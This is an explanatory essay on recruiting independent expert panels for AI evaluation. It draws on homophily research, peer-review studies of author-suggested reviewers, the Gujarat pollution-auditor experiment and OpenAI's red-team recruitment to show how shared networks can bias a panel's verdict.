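# Recruiting independent experts to evaluate AI systems when nominations come from shared networks

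## What expert panels do and how shared networks bias them

An expert panel in AI evaluation is a group of specialists who test an AI system, rate its outputs or judge its risks. A company may ask doctors to grade a medical chatbot's answers before its release, or a government may ask virologists whether a model's laboratory advice would help someone build a weapon. Expert panels include external red teams, which are people from outside a company who look for flaws and harmful behaviour in its systems. Organisers often find panel members by asking acquaintances for names, which is quick and usually produces competent people, but those people tend to think like the person who asked.

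### Why AI systems go before outside experts

A developer knows its system better than anyone else does, but it also wants the system to pass. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares this to a company auditing its own accounts. The work may be careful and the report candid, but the company is still evaluating itself. The paper offers its own method as the remedy, so its argument should be treated with slight caution. However, developers now say much the same about themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists blind spots and "self-confirmation" as dangers that outside assessors protect against.

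Some American states have started to legislate for independent evaluation. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028, and California has created an official designation for independent verification organisations but doesn't require developers to hire one (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). For now, the companies that build the most advanced models still largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that developers control access to their models, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. Developers therefore usually choose their own evaluators from among the people they can reach.

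### The three jobs of a panel

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists four goals for outside testers: discovering new risks, attacking existing safeguards, adding specialist knowledge to risk assessments, and giving an independent assessment. These goals can be grouped by what a panel has to deliver into three jobs, each with different recruitment requirements.

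One job of an expert panel is to find flaws. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech function found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. Any single tester can show that such a flaw exists, so a panel with this job needs people who will look in different places, but it need not resemble the profession as a whole.

Panels are also used to estimate how a target population, meaning all the experts the panel has to represent, would judge. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical language models, had two separate groups of physicians grade the same answers. The first group had 90 people, 80 of them residents still in training, and the second had 45, nearly all of them attending physicians. Across 82,500 matched decisions per group, the physicians agreed substantially but unevenly. The hard cases were often answers that sounded plausible but left something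 implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of seniority, but it shows that grades can still depend on who the graders are, even when they are trained and share a scoring scheme.

The remaining job is to give a verdict that others can trust. Ahmad and colleagues expect independent experts to strengthen trust by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. Perceived conflicts matter because readers may distrust even a correct verdict if they have reason to think the company chose friendly judges.

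A single panel may do all of this at once. In 2025 OpenAI described how specialists had tried their own biological scenarios on versions of its models that answer any request. The specialists scored how much the guidance would help a novice, and the company used the results in its release decisions. The specialists were probing for dangers and estimating a risk, and publishing the exercise also lent the release some outside authority.

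### Homophily, and how much of it is just arithmetic

Homophily is the tendency of people to be connected to others who resemble them. For expert panels, the most important similarities are in views, training, employer or funder. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed decades of research and found the pattern in marriage, friendship, work and advice. They distinguish status homophily, based on characteristics such as education or occupation, from value homophily, based on attitudes and beliefs, and suspect that much value homophily derives from status homophily. A doctor who recommends old colleagues may therefore select people with similar opinions without ever thinking about those opinions, because they share the same training.

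Some of this resemblance follows from group sizes alone. If 80 per cent of a profession holds a view, a person who picked names at random would still pick mostly people who hold it. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily, and the excess beyond it inbreeding homophily. Coleman's index, which dates from the 1950s, measures the excess by comparing the number of choices people make within their own group with the number that chance would produce (*Homophily in Complex Networks*, 2025).

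 The formula is

$$H = \frac{q - w}{1 - w}$$

where $w$ is the group's share of the population and $q$ is the share of its members' choices that stay inside the group. Zero means no more than chance; one means that the group chooses only itself. *Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (2012) applies the formula to scientific citations, specifically those that its model treats as random. One field held 10 per cent of the papers and sent 10 per cent of such citations to itself, for an index of zero. Another held 8 per cent of the papers and sent 69 per cent to itself, for an index of 0.67.

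Raw percentages can mislead unless they are compared with the make-up of the pool. *Gender bias in scholarly peer review* (Helmer, Schottdorf and colleagues, 2017) examines how editors at 142 journals appointed reviewers. Women made up 30 per cent of the available reviewers. Men made up 73 per cent of the reviewers appointed by male editors, and women made up 33 per cent of those appointed by female editors. Both figures exceed the gender-blind expectation by about three points, although the raw percentages suggest a strong same-gender preference only among male editors. The excess persisted when the researchers compared each editor's choices only with reviewers close by in the network.

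An excess of ties between similar people does not by itself show personal preference, because McPherson and colleagues also count the effects of workplaces and associations in that excess. Similarly, *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape* notes that co-authors' apparent preference for their own gender may partly reflect race, ethnicity or career stage.

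### From the network to the result

Suppose a company wants 30 clinicians to judge a medical chatbot. One question is whether the chatbot should be allowed to tell a patient with mild symptoms to wait at home without involving a clinician. In this invented example, 40 per cent of all clinicians would accept that.

The company's head of clinical safety starts with five clinicians she knows, four of whom accept the advice. Each of the five names five more. Clinicians who accept the advice choose others who accept it for 70 per cent of their nominations, and those who object choose fellow objectors for 80 per cent of theirs (a Coleman index of 0.5 for both groups). Of the 25 nominees, 15 accept the advice. The full panel of 30 therefore approves it by 19 to 11, whereas a panel that mirrored the profession would reject it by 18 to 12.

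Both the starting five and the excess homophily skew the panel toward people who accept the advice. If the five had named people without regard to resemblance, the panel would have had 14 who accept it, which is still too many but no longer a majority. Survey researchers call this snowball sampling, in which people already recruited nominate others and no one's chance of selection is known.

Besides voting, the 30 clinicians decide what to type into the chatbot. If nearly all of them trained in large hospitals, they may test it thoroughly on chest pain and drug doses but never ask what a patient who cannot afford the drug should do. The omission would cause no disagreement on the panel because no one would notice it.

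The harm from shared networks depends on what the panel is asked to do. If it is asked to find flaws, the ones a one-sided panel finds are still real, but it misses the ones it doesn't look for. If it is asked to estimate professional opinion, the estimate itself is biased, and adding nominees from the same circle makes it look more stable without making it more accurate. If it is asked for a verdict, 30 signatures look like 30 separate confirmations when many of them rest on the same few assumptions.

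However, a nominator who tries to pack a panel with allies may be less successful than she thinks. McPherson and colleagues note that people tend to assume their friends agree with them, when in fact they avoid discussing subjects they disagree on.

Nominations could follow existing divisions in AI research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 conference papers by safety researchers, who concentrate on existential risk and the control of very capable systems, and ethics researchers, who concentrate on fairness, accountability and present harms. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of co-author links joined people of the same camp. Some of those links would be expected by chance, so a comparison with a network with randomly assigned labels is a better measure of the separation. Chains of at most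 five co-author links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5 per cent in the random-label network. The gap is moderate, and co-authorship is only a rough proxy for the acquaintance that leads to a nomination. Still, a developer who starts from one camp and follows recommendations will have some trouble reaching the other, which has different views about which risks deserve a panel's time.

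### Conflict of interest, personal tie, shared outlook

Rules on independence mostly concern money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that everyone else involved disclose any equity they hold. Such rules address conflicts of interest, in which an expert stands to gain or lose from the outcome. The gain can be a fee or, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, early access to new models, which can give testers an advantage in research or business.

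A personal tie can bias an expert who gains nothing from a good rating. For example, a cardiologist who trained alongside the company's medical director may read a doubtful answer generously. The evaluation itself can also create ties. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. That should improve the evaluators' access, but it will also make them colleagues of the people whose work they judge.

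People can share an outlook without having financial ties or knowing each other. A geriatrician who has never met anyone at the company may have learned from the same textbooks, attended the same conferences and formed the same idea of what a safe answer looks like. She can truthfully declare that she has no conflict of interest. All 25 nominees on the illustrative panel can do the same, and the panel would still lean 19 to 11. Kalkar and colleagues discuss financial independence at length but leave political and ideological conflicts for further research.

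A shared outlook is often just shared knowledge. Cardiologists agree about many things because the evidence is good, and a panel that excluded everyone with the prevailing view would be absurd. A shared outlook therefore calls for a different response from a bribe. But agreement among people from one circle looks the same whether it comes from the evidence or from the circle's influence, and only people from outside the circle can help tell which.

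The bias can also work against the developer. If the head of clinical safety had come from a patient-safety campaign, four of her first five clinicians might have objected to the chatbot's advice. By the same illustrative arithmetic, eight or nine panel members would then accept the advice, compared with 12 if the panel matched the profession's split. A regulator who recruits through a network of the industry's critics can expect a similar bias. A single panel can also be biased in both directions, if its members judge a model harshly on biological weapons but give little attention to the quality of its answers in poorer countries.

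### OpenAI's recruitment of testers for GPT-4

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4, the language model it released the following March. More than 50 experts took part, from fields including fairness, alignment research (work on making AI systems act as their makers intend), misinformation, chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose these fields partly because earlier models had shown risks there and partly because users were interested in them. It selected the experts for their previous research or experience.

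The company acknowledged in 2023 that its testers tended to have higher degrees or industry experience, and that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. It thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted particular risks and how they probed the model's politics, values and default behaviour. It added that its way of finding researchers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies were already focused on.

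This admission concerns outlook rather than money. It matters because the testers' first findings guided later safety research and further rounds of testing. The case is limited as evidence. OpenAI said it reached out to researchers and professionals but did not explain how it found them, so nominations may or may not have played a large part. It also described the influence on the results as likely but did not measure it.

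*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises, including one on GPT-4. Crowdworkers with little time kept to harms that were easy to provoke. Handpicked experts explored risks in more detail, but the choice of experts affected which risks they prioritized. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) still listed the selection of red teamers as an open question and noted that non-disclosure agreements often hide the practice.

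OpenAI has since recruited more widely. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it worked with more than 100 external red teamers on GPT-4o, who spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. This largely addresses the complaint about English-speaking Western testers. It is weak evidence that the testers came from separate networks, because experts from 29 countries can still have the same few supervisors, conferences and funders.

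## Evidence that the choice of experts changes the verdict

OpenAI thought that its choice of testers had influenced its findings about GPT-4, but it did not measure by how much. Better measurements come from scientific journals, where editors ask other scientists to review a paper before publishing it. Many journals let authors suggest reviewers, which puts them in much the same position as a developer who suggests evaluators. The editor can invite the suggested reviewers, find others or do both. Because reviewers from both sources often read the same paper, researchers can compare their verdicts directly.

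### Reviewers suggested by authors

A lenient reviewer can still be careful. *Differences in Review Quality and Recommendations for Publication* (Schroter, Tite and colleagues, 2006) measured both leniency and care at ten biomedical journals. Editors chose reviewers as usual, and if they had not picked anyone from the author's list, the journals' staff invited one more reviewer from it. This produced 788 reviews of 329 papers. Trained raters, who did not know who had written each review or who had suggested the reviewer, scored its quality from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether it identified the weaknesses of the method and supported its comments with evidence from the paper. Reviewers suggested by authors averaged 2.58 and those chosen by editors 2.64, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

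The recommendations differed more. At the seven journals that collected them, 57 per cent of the suggested reviewers recommended acceptance with at most minor revisions and 13 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 46 and 24 per cent of the reviewers the editors chose. If clinicians judging the medical chatbot's advice approved it at the same rates, 30 clinicians suggested by the company would approve it by about 17 to 13, while 30 chosen by someone else would reject it by about 16 to 14. These panels are only illustrative, but a gap of 11 percentage points can reverse a majority when opinion is fairly evenly divided.

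*Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) also found no reliable difference in quality between the two groups' reviews, in a sample of 800 from three biology and medical journals. But in the two journals where every paper had one reviewer of each kind, about two-thirds of the suggested reviewers recommended acceptance and only 2 to 5 per cent recommended rejection.

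It made little difference in that study whether the authors learned the reviewers' names. Schroter and colleagues did find more leniency at the one journal that revealed names, but from too few papers to estimate the size of the effect. Even publishing the reviews doesn't seem to eliminate the leniency. Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?*, studied 552 papers at an atmospheric science journal that publishes the exchanges between reviewers and authors. Suggested reviewers there were 30 to 42 per cent more favourable, according to a summary by Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*.

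### From individual leniency to accepted papers

Two larger comparisons follow papers through to the editor's decision. Acuna and colleagues used 7,965 neuroscience papers submitted to the large online journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. AIP Publishing's *Integrity in Peer Review*, presented in 2026, covers more than 35,000 papers submitted to 37 of the publisher's journals between January 2024 and June 2025. The table gives the share of papers accepted.

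| Source | All reviewers suggested by the authors | Some suggested | None suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acuna and colleagues | 89% | 79% | 67% |
| AIP Publishing | 89% | 78% | 61% |

The two sets of figures are very similar, even though they come from different fields and are more than a decade apart. But they probably overstate the reviewers' influence, because each column contains different papers. Willing, sympathetic reviewers may be easier to find for a strong paper in a well-established field.

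Comparing reviewers of the same paper removes that problem, and the gap shrinks. Acuna and colleagues scored recommendations in one-point steps, from rejection through major and minor revision to acceptance. Suggested reviewers' recommendations scored 0.36 points higher than those of the editors' choices across all papers, and 0.22 points higher when both kinds reviewed the same paper. In the AIP data, when both kinds judged the same paper, suggested reviewers recommended rejection 12 per cent of the time and the editors' choices 18 per cent.

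Small differences between individual reviewers add up when everyone on a panel leans the same way. Suppose an editor rejects a paper if either of two reviewers says so, and the reviewers decide independently at the AIP rates. Two suggested reviewers would let 77 per cent of papers through (0.88 squared), and two of the editor's choices would let 67 per cent through (0.82 squared). The six-point gap between individuals becomes a ten-point gap between panels. This is still far short of the 28 points in the table, so under this simple rule most of the difference would have to come from the papers or the editors.

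Not every study finds an effect. *How many submissions does it take to discover friendly suggested reviewers?* (2022) lists one study in which author-suggested and editor-chosen reviewers did not differ significantly on the same submission, two that found no effect on acceptance, and some fields in which the difference vanished. The leniency can also fade as a paper improves. *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* (Wager, Parkin and Tamber, 2006) compared pairs of reviews for 100 papers at medical journals. Suggested reviewers were more favourable at first, but after the authors had responded to the criticism, 65 suggested reviewers and 66 editor-chosen reviewers recommended acceptance.

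Editors may also correct for some of the leniency. In Schroter and colleagues' study, the two kinds of reviewer disagreed on 106 papers, and the final decisions agreed with each kind almost equally often. An AI panel may have no one in the editor's role. If the developer only counts its 30 clinicians' votes, the result will include any leniency they share.

### Closeness without friendship

Authors may suggest their friends, in which case a journal could solve much of the problem by excluding friends. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) tested whether that would be enough. It used the same *PLOS ONE* records as Acuna and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence, but it examined a different question, which was how close each reviewer was to the authors in the network of scientists who have written papers together.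 The paper assigned distance 1 to reviewers who had written with one of the authors, distance 2 to those who had only written with an author's co-author, and distance 3 to everyone further away.

Their model of the first round of reviews is, in simplified notation,

$$s_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta d_{ij} + \gamma x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is reviewer $i$'s score for paper $j$, from 1 for rejection to 4 for acceptance, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The term $x_{ij}$ stands for the reviewer's prominence and number of co-authors, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ for everything left unexplained. The important term is $\alpha_j$, a separate constant for each paper. It absorbs whatever all reviewers of a paper have in common, including the paper's quality, so $\beta$ depends only on differences between people who read the same paper.

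The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.107, so each step away from the authors lowered the score by about a tenth of a point. The estimate was about twice as large without the constants for each paper, which means that roughly half of the raw association arose because closer reviewers received papers that other reviewers also liked. In a related model, the predicted chance that a reviewer would recommend rejection rose from 7.1 per cent at distance 1 to 20.4 per cent at distance 3.

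*PLOS ONE* is an unlikely place to find reviewers favouring their friends. The journal asks them to judge whether the science is valid, not whether it is important or exciting, and it has room for every paper that passes. Favouring a friend therefore gains a reviewer little and doesn't take a place from a competitor.

Friendship also doesn't explain the pattern of scores well. Reviewers at distance 2 scored papers 0.14 points lower than the authors' own co-authors did, but 0.09 points higher than reviewers at distance 3, and the two differences were statistically indistinguishable. Someone who has only written with an author's co-author should have little reason to do the author a favour. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the better explanation is "schools of thought", groups of researchers who share assumptions about which methods and evidence to trust. For example, neuroscientists disagree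 about how much studies of mice reveal about humans. A reviewer who trusts mouse studies will find more of them valid, whoever wrote them.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because two scientists who have never published together may still be friends, former colleagues or regular companions at conferences, and a co-authorship network would miss those ties. But the finding still counts against any rule that excludes only people with direct ties. In the running example, the geriatrician who knew no one at the company would be eligible under such a rule and could still favor the company.

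### A small effect on one reviewer, a larger one on a panel

Distance and the reviewer's prominence together explained less than 1 per cent of the differences between reviewers of the same paper. Reviewers disagreed for many other reasons, and their agreement in the first round was 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. These figures don't by themselves show that an author is wrong to worry about the reviewers' networks.

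Averaging many judgements reduces the effect of individual quirks but not of a leaning the reviewers share. First-round scores in the *PLOS ONE* data had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.86 points. If reviewers erred independently, the standard deviation would be about 0.61 for the average of two scores and about 0.16 for the average of 30. The gap between scores from co-authors and those from the most distant reviewers was 0.23 points. Chance error would usually exceed that gap with two reviewers, but with 30 reviewers from the same circle, the gap is larger than the typical chance error.

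This calculation is illustrative, since no journal asks 30 people to review a paper. It also treats the members of a circle as independent apart from their shared leaning, which overstates their independence. Still, it suggests that findings from peer review matter more for a large AI panel than the small share of explained variation implies.

### Do close reviewers just know the work better?

People who work near the authors usually understand their research. Schroter and colleagues thought this was a more plausible reason than friendship for the leniency of author-suggested reviewers. In their view, authors suggest specialists who can see why a paper matters, while reviewers chosen by an editor may be less interested in the subject or may even want the paper rejected. If so, the lenient verdict might be right and the editors' reviewers too harsh.

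Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a 1994 economics study by Laband and Piette of editors who shared an employer or a doctoral university with authors they published. Papers by these authors received about four more citations on average than papers by authors without such a connection. This could mean that the editors used their contacts to attract good work, but citations are a doubtful measure of quality here because well-connected authors may also have more friends to cite them.

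Reviewers who know an applicant may also have useful information that isn't in the application. This matters in competitions for research grants and fellowships, where reviewers have to predict what someone will do. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a Swedish fellowship competition in which applicants from a reviewer's own institution gained 0.22 points on a four-point scale, and some of that bonus could reflect real knowledge. Favoring a connection is harder to justify when reviewing a finished paper, because everything the reviewer needs should be on the page. Clinicians who grade a chatbot's answers are more like reviewers of a finished paper, although someone who knows how the company built the chatbot may still interpret an odd answer better.

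Blinded raters found that suggested reviewers did not write better reviews, though one might expect them to if superior knowledge explained their leniency. Acuna and colleagues found that editors rated suggested reviewers' work slightly lower, but those editors knew which reviewers they had picked themselves and may have rated their own choices too generously. These ratings don't settle whether superior knowledge explains the leniency, because they mostly measure how thorough and constructive a review is, and a thorough review can still reach the wrong conclusion.

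Kowalczuk and colleagues also compared each reviewer's recommendation with the final decision. In two of the three journals they studied, reviewers whom a paper's authors had not suggested predicted that decision better than those the authors had suggested. The journals rejected 30 papers that only the non-suggested reviewer wanted to reject. They accepted just six that the suggested reviewer wanted to accept and the non-suggested reviewer wanted to reject.

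The test is partly circular because the editor reads the reviews before deciding, so the result is weaker evidence in favor of the independent reviewers than it seems. Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025) found in *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review* that editors who face disagreement tend to side with the most negative reviewer. With such an editor, the harsher reviewer would predict the outcome better even if the harshness was a mistake.

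*PLOS ONE* also let authors name reviewers they opposed, and editors occasionally used one anyway. On 42 papers where Acuna and colleagues could compare them with the editor's own choices, the opposed reviewers scored the same paper 0.80 points lower. Authors presumably oppose people who know their field well, such as rivals, so familiarity with the work doesn't automatically make a reviewer lenient. A reviewer's score seems to depend on which side of a dispute they are on, and authors are good at telling which side that is. The sample is small, though, and some of the opposed reviewers may have had personal grudges.

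Teplitskiy and colleagues can say that the choice of reviewer shifts the verdict, but they had no independent measure of a paper's quality, so they cannot say whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too strict. They advise recruiting from several networks rather than simply removing the nearest people, and AIP Publishing likewise recommends mixing suggested and independent reviewers. This advice is sensible whether close experts are biased or just well informed. An organiser who can't tell which is true should want both close and distant experts on the panel, and should want to know where they disagree.

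### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had what the peer review studies lack, which is a way to check who was right. Industrial plants there that could cause heavy pollution had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions each year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the comparison group carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

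- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, compared with the average of about 24,000 that comparison plants reported paying.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's measurements, without telling the plant when.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched the engineers' readings.

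The engineers also took measurements at some of the comparison plants, where 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Under the new arrangements, such false readings were 80 per cent less likely. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for plants in the new system than for plants that had hired them directly. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The experiment is strong evidence that the terms of employment can change a verdict, but it did not test the effect of shared outlook, because the auditors' training and opinions were the same in both groups. An AI developer could copy every part of the Gujarat scheme and still recruit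 30 clinicians from the same circle.

The experiment also cannot show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Random assignment stops a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the work may still skip the measurements. A generous fee without checks still allows bribes, and checks alone do little if auditors need a reputation for leniency to get hired again. The researchers have separate, non-randomized evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Anyone who introduces only random assignment or only the central fund for AI evaluators should not expect an 80 per cent improvement.

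The auditing was also unusually bad to begin with. Auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some never took the measurements. Experts who test AI systems may start with more to lose from a dishonest report, but their work may also be harder to check. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutants, but there may be no agreed answer to whether a chatbot should have told a patient to wait at home.

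### Direct evidence from AI evaluation

Studies of AI panels are more relevant but offer weaker comparisons. In the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, experts and crowdworkers examined different risks, and the experts also had more time and sometimes used versions of the models without safeguards. Crowdworkers given a month and a model without safeguards might have found the same things. Only half of the exercises published specific examples of harmful behaviour, so outsiders could not compare the findings in detail.

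Comparisons are fairer when different people judge the same material. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which members of a stereotyped group and outsiders rated the same AI conversations containing stereotypes. Members of the group rated them as more harmful. The paper also cites work on healthcare systems in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

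These results show that the choice of raters can change an AI evaluation, but the raters differed in identity or profession, not in their ties to the developer. Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether those ties matter either. They recruited 20 people who had experienced prejudice as students or graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, and studied how these participants used that experience to provoke biased answers. They didn't compare them with people who lacked that experience doing the same task.

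Roytburg and Miller measured who writes papers with whom among AI safety and AI ethics researchers, but did not test whether the two camps would grade the same model differently. Teplitskiy and colleagues' results make it plausible that they would, since neuroscientists judged work more harshly when it came from people further from them in a co-authorship network. But safety and ethics researchers might be equally distant from a developer and still disagree about which failures matter. The two groups of Chinese physicians in *ClinConsensus* did grade identical answers, but they differed mainly in seniority.

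None of these studies isolates the effect of sharing the developer's views. A direct test would compare close experts, who have ties to the developer's circle, with distant experts, who don't, and match the two groups in specialty and experience. In the running example, both groups of clinicians would grade the same chatbot answers for the same fee from the same neutral body. A separate team would have planted errors in some of the answers and confirmed that the others were sound. If the close clinicians missed more of the planted errors, that would suggest bias. If the distant clinicians rejected more of the sound answers, that would suggest the close clinicians knew the subject better.

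## Defining the expert population and listing candidates without nominations

Anyone who wants both close and distant experts on a panel first has to decide who counts as an expert. Organisers often skip this step and instead think of a few good people, then describe the panel in words that fit them. If the company's head of clinical safety already has five hospital consultants in mind, "senior clinician with hospital experience" will seem a natural requirement, and it will exclude family doctors and nurses without anyone having decided to exclude them. She can guard against this by writing down the target population, dating the document and showing it to someone outside the company before anyone proposes a name.

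### Skills and disagreements

For the medical chatbot, the target population could be every clinician who holds a licence in the developer's country, has practised for at least three years and regularly advises patients on whether to seek care. That includes nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors. The organiser then lists the skills the panel needs, as in this example table.

| Role | Skill the panel needs | Evidence that a person has it |
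|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | Telling minor illness from the early stages of serious illness | Three years in general practice |
| Emergency physician | Knowing which delays are dangerous | Three years in an emergency department |
| Nurse on a telephone advice line | Judging urgency without seeing the patient | One year on such a line |
| Pharmacist | Spotting wrong doses and drug interactions | Current work with patients |
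| Geriatrician or paediatrician | Recognising symptoms that differ in the very old or very young | Specialist registration |
| Clinician in a remote or poor area | Knowing which advice patients cannot follow | Two years of work in such an area |

An outsider can check everything in the last column. "Respected in the field" would not belong there, because people usually find out who is respected by asking around.

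In a similar table for OpenAI's external red teams, Ahmad and colleagues pair each area of testing with questions. For medicine, they ask what the model can and cannot do, whether it is overconfident and whether it invents citations. For every area, they suggest asking "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The company's staff usually set the first priorities because they know the model best, and the outside testers then refine or widen them. This is practical, but a specialist whose field the staff left out may never get the chance to add it.

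Two people with the same skills can still reach opposite verdicts, so the document should also list the questions on which qualified people disagree. For the chatbot, these might include:

- How many missed emergencies, if any, are an acceptable price for sparing patients unnecessary visits?
- May a chatbot tell a patient to wait at home without involving a clinician?
- Should the panel compare the chatbot with a good doctor, or with what patients use now, which may be a search engine?
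- Should an answer follow the national guideline when many specialists think the guideline is out of date?

A question belongs on the list if people who meet the skill requirements take both sides and the answer could change the panel's verdict. Whether vaccines cause autism does not qualify, because people with those skills are not divided on it. Organisers can find such disagreements in guidelines that differ between countries, dissenting statements from committees and the letters pages of journals.

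The list helps the organiser check later whether the panel covers the main positions. However, a developer that knew each candidate's answers could be tempted to pick members who would reach the verdict it wanted, so someone other than the developer should collect and keep the answers.

### Wide coverage or known proportions

A search for flaws can depend on members of very small groups. Suppose that 5 per cent of eligible clinicians work in remote areas, and only they would notice that the chatbot keeps sending patients to a pharmacy two hours away. If a group makes up a share $g$ of the population, the chance that a random panel of $n$ people includes at least one of its members is

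$$1 - (1 - g)^n$$

If remote clinicians make up 5 per cent of the population ($g = 0.05$), a random panel of 30 ($n = 30$) has a 79 per cent chance of including at least one, so about one panel in five would have none. For a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population, more than half of such panels would have none. An organiser looking for flaws should deliberately include people from these small groups, in numbers well above their share of the population.

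The same choice would distort an estimate of professional opinion. Three remote clinicians out of 30 would have twice the influence that their share of the profession justifies. The organiser can correct for this by giving their answers less weight, but only if she knows how large each group is and how likely each person was to be selected. An estimate therefore needs a list of the population from which to draw names at random, whereas a search for flaws does not.

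If a verdict is meant to win public trust, outsiders must be able to check the rule used to select the panel. When one panel has to serve several purposes, a reasonable compromise is to draw most members at random, add a few for coverage, and exclude those few from the estimate.

### Eligibility rules that remove opinions

Some requirements that sound technical also select for opinions. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of language models' social intelligence that was built with the help of 23 experts. Each expert needed graduate training in a relevant field, at least three years of experience in one, and hands-on experience with at least three mainstream AI tools. The people who wrote and checked the test questions had to meet the same conditions. Qi and colleagues sensibly wanted experts who were familiar with current systems, but the rule about AI tools excludes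 a psychologist who avoids them because she thinks they damage people's social intelligence.

Qi and colleagues did not measure whether the rule affected their results, but a hypothetical example shows how it could affect the chatbot panel. Suppose that 60 per cent of clinicians have used three AI tools and half of these accept the chatbot's wait-at-home advice, compared with a quarter of the other clinicians. Overall, 40 per cent accept it, as before. If the organiser chose the panel at random from experienced users only, an average of 15 members would accept the advice, compared with 12 if the organiser chose from all clinicians.

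Lack of experience can be a good reason to treat someone's answers differently. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of programmers, left nine people who had never programmed with AI out of its main analysis and analysed them separately, because their ratings reflected expectations rather than practice. Clinicians who grade a chatbot's answers, however, hardly need earlier experience with AI, and an hour's instruction would probably teach them what they need. OpenAI's 2023 call for its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside testers, did not require experience with AI either.

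However, that call's criteria included being "passionate about improving AI safety". Someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated would have trouble meeting this criterion, and so might a critic who thinks testing a company's products only helps sell them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a milder version of the same problem. It reports the judgements of 272 experts, 269 of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They should know the subject, but few people spend two years on a risk they consider negligible. The group can therefore help to rank risks against one another, but is less suited to showing how worried AI experts are in general. The experts were also concentrated geographically. Of the 211 whose region the study lists, 167 were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa.

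For each eligibility rule, the organiser can ask whom it would exclude and what those people would probably have said. If it would exclude the sceptics, she should look for another way to ensure that the experts have the required skill.

### Where to find names

A sampling frame is a list of the target population from which an organiser can draw people. The main alternatives to nominations differ in how close they come to providing one.

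| Source of names | Whom it tends to miss | Can the organiser draw at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Professional register | Experts in fields without licences, and experts abroad | Yes |
| Author or editorial list | People who practise but do not publish, and staff whose employers keep their work secret | Yes, among those listed |
| Open call | People who are busy, indifferent or distrustful, or who never see it | Only among applicants |
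| Paid expert marketplace | People who do not need the income or object to the work | Only among members |

For the chatbot panel, registers are the best starting point. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists generally need a licence to practise, so the registers include nearly all of them, whether or not anyone at the company has heard of them. But a register may include people who have stopped seeing patients, and it seldom shows who has worked on a telephone advice line. The organiser would therefore draw more names than she needs and then ask those people about the skills in the table.

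AI research has no register, so O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, had to build a list for what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They collected 43,325 papers that researchers had posted to an online repository in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 different authors, and the team invited 99,516 of them at random. Random selection kept the team from favouring people it knew, but the list left out researchers who had posted no papers there. The survey was also only in English, which may have made it hard for some invitees to answer.

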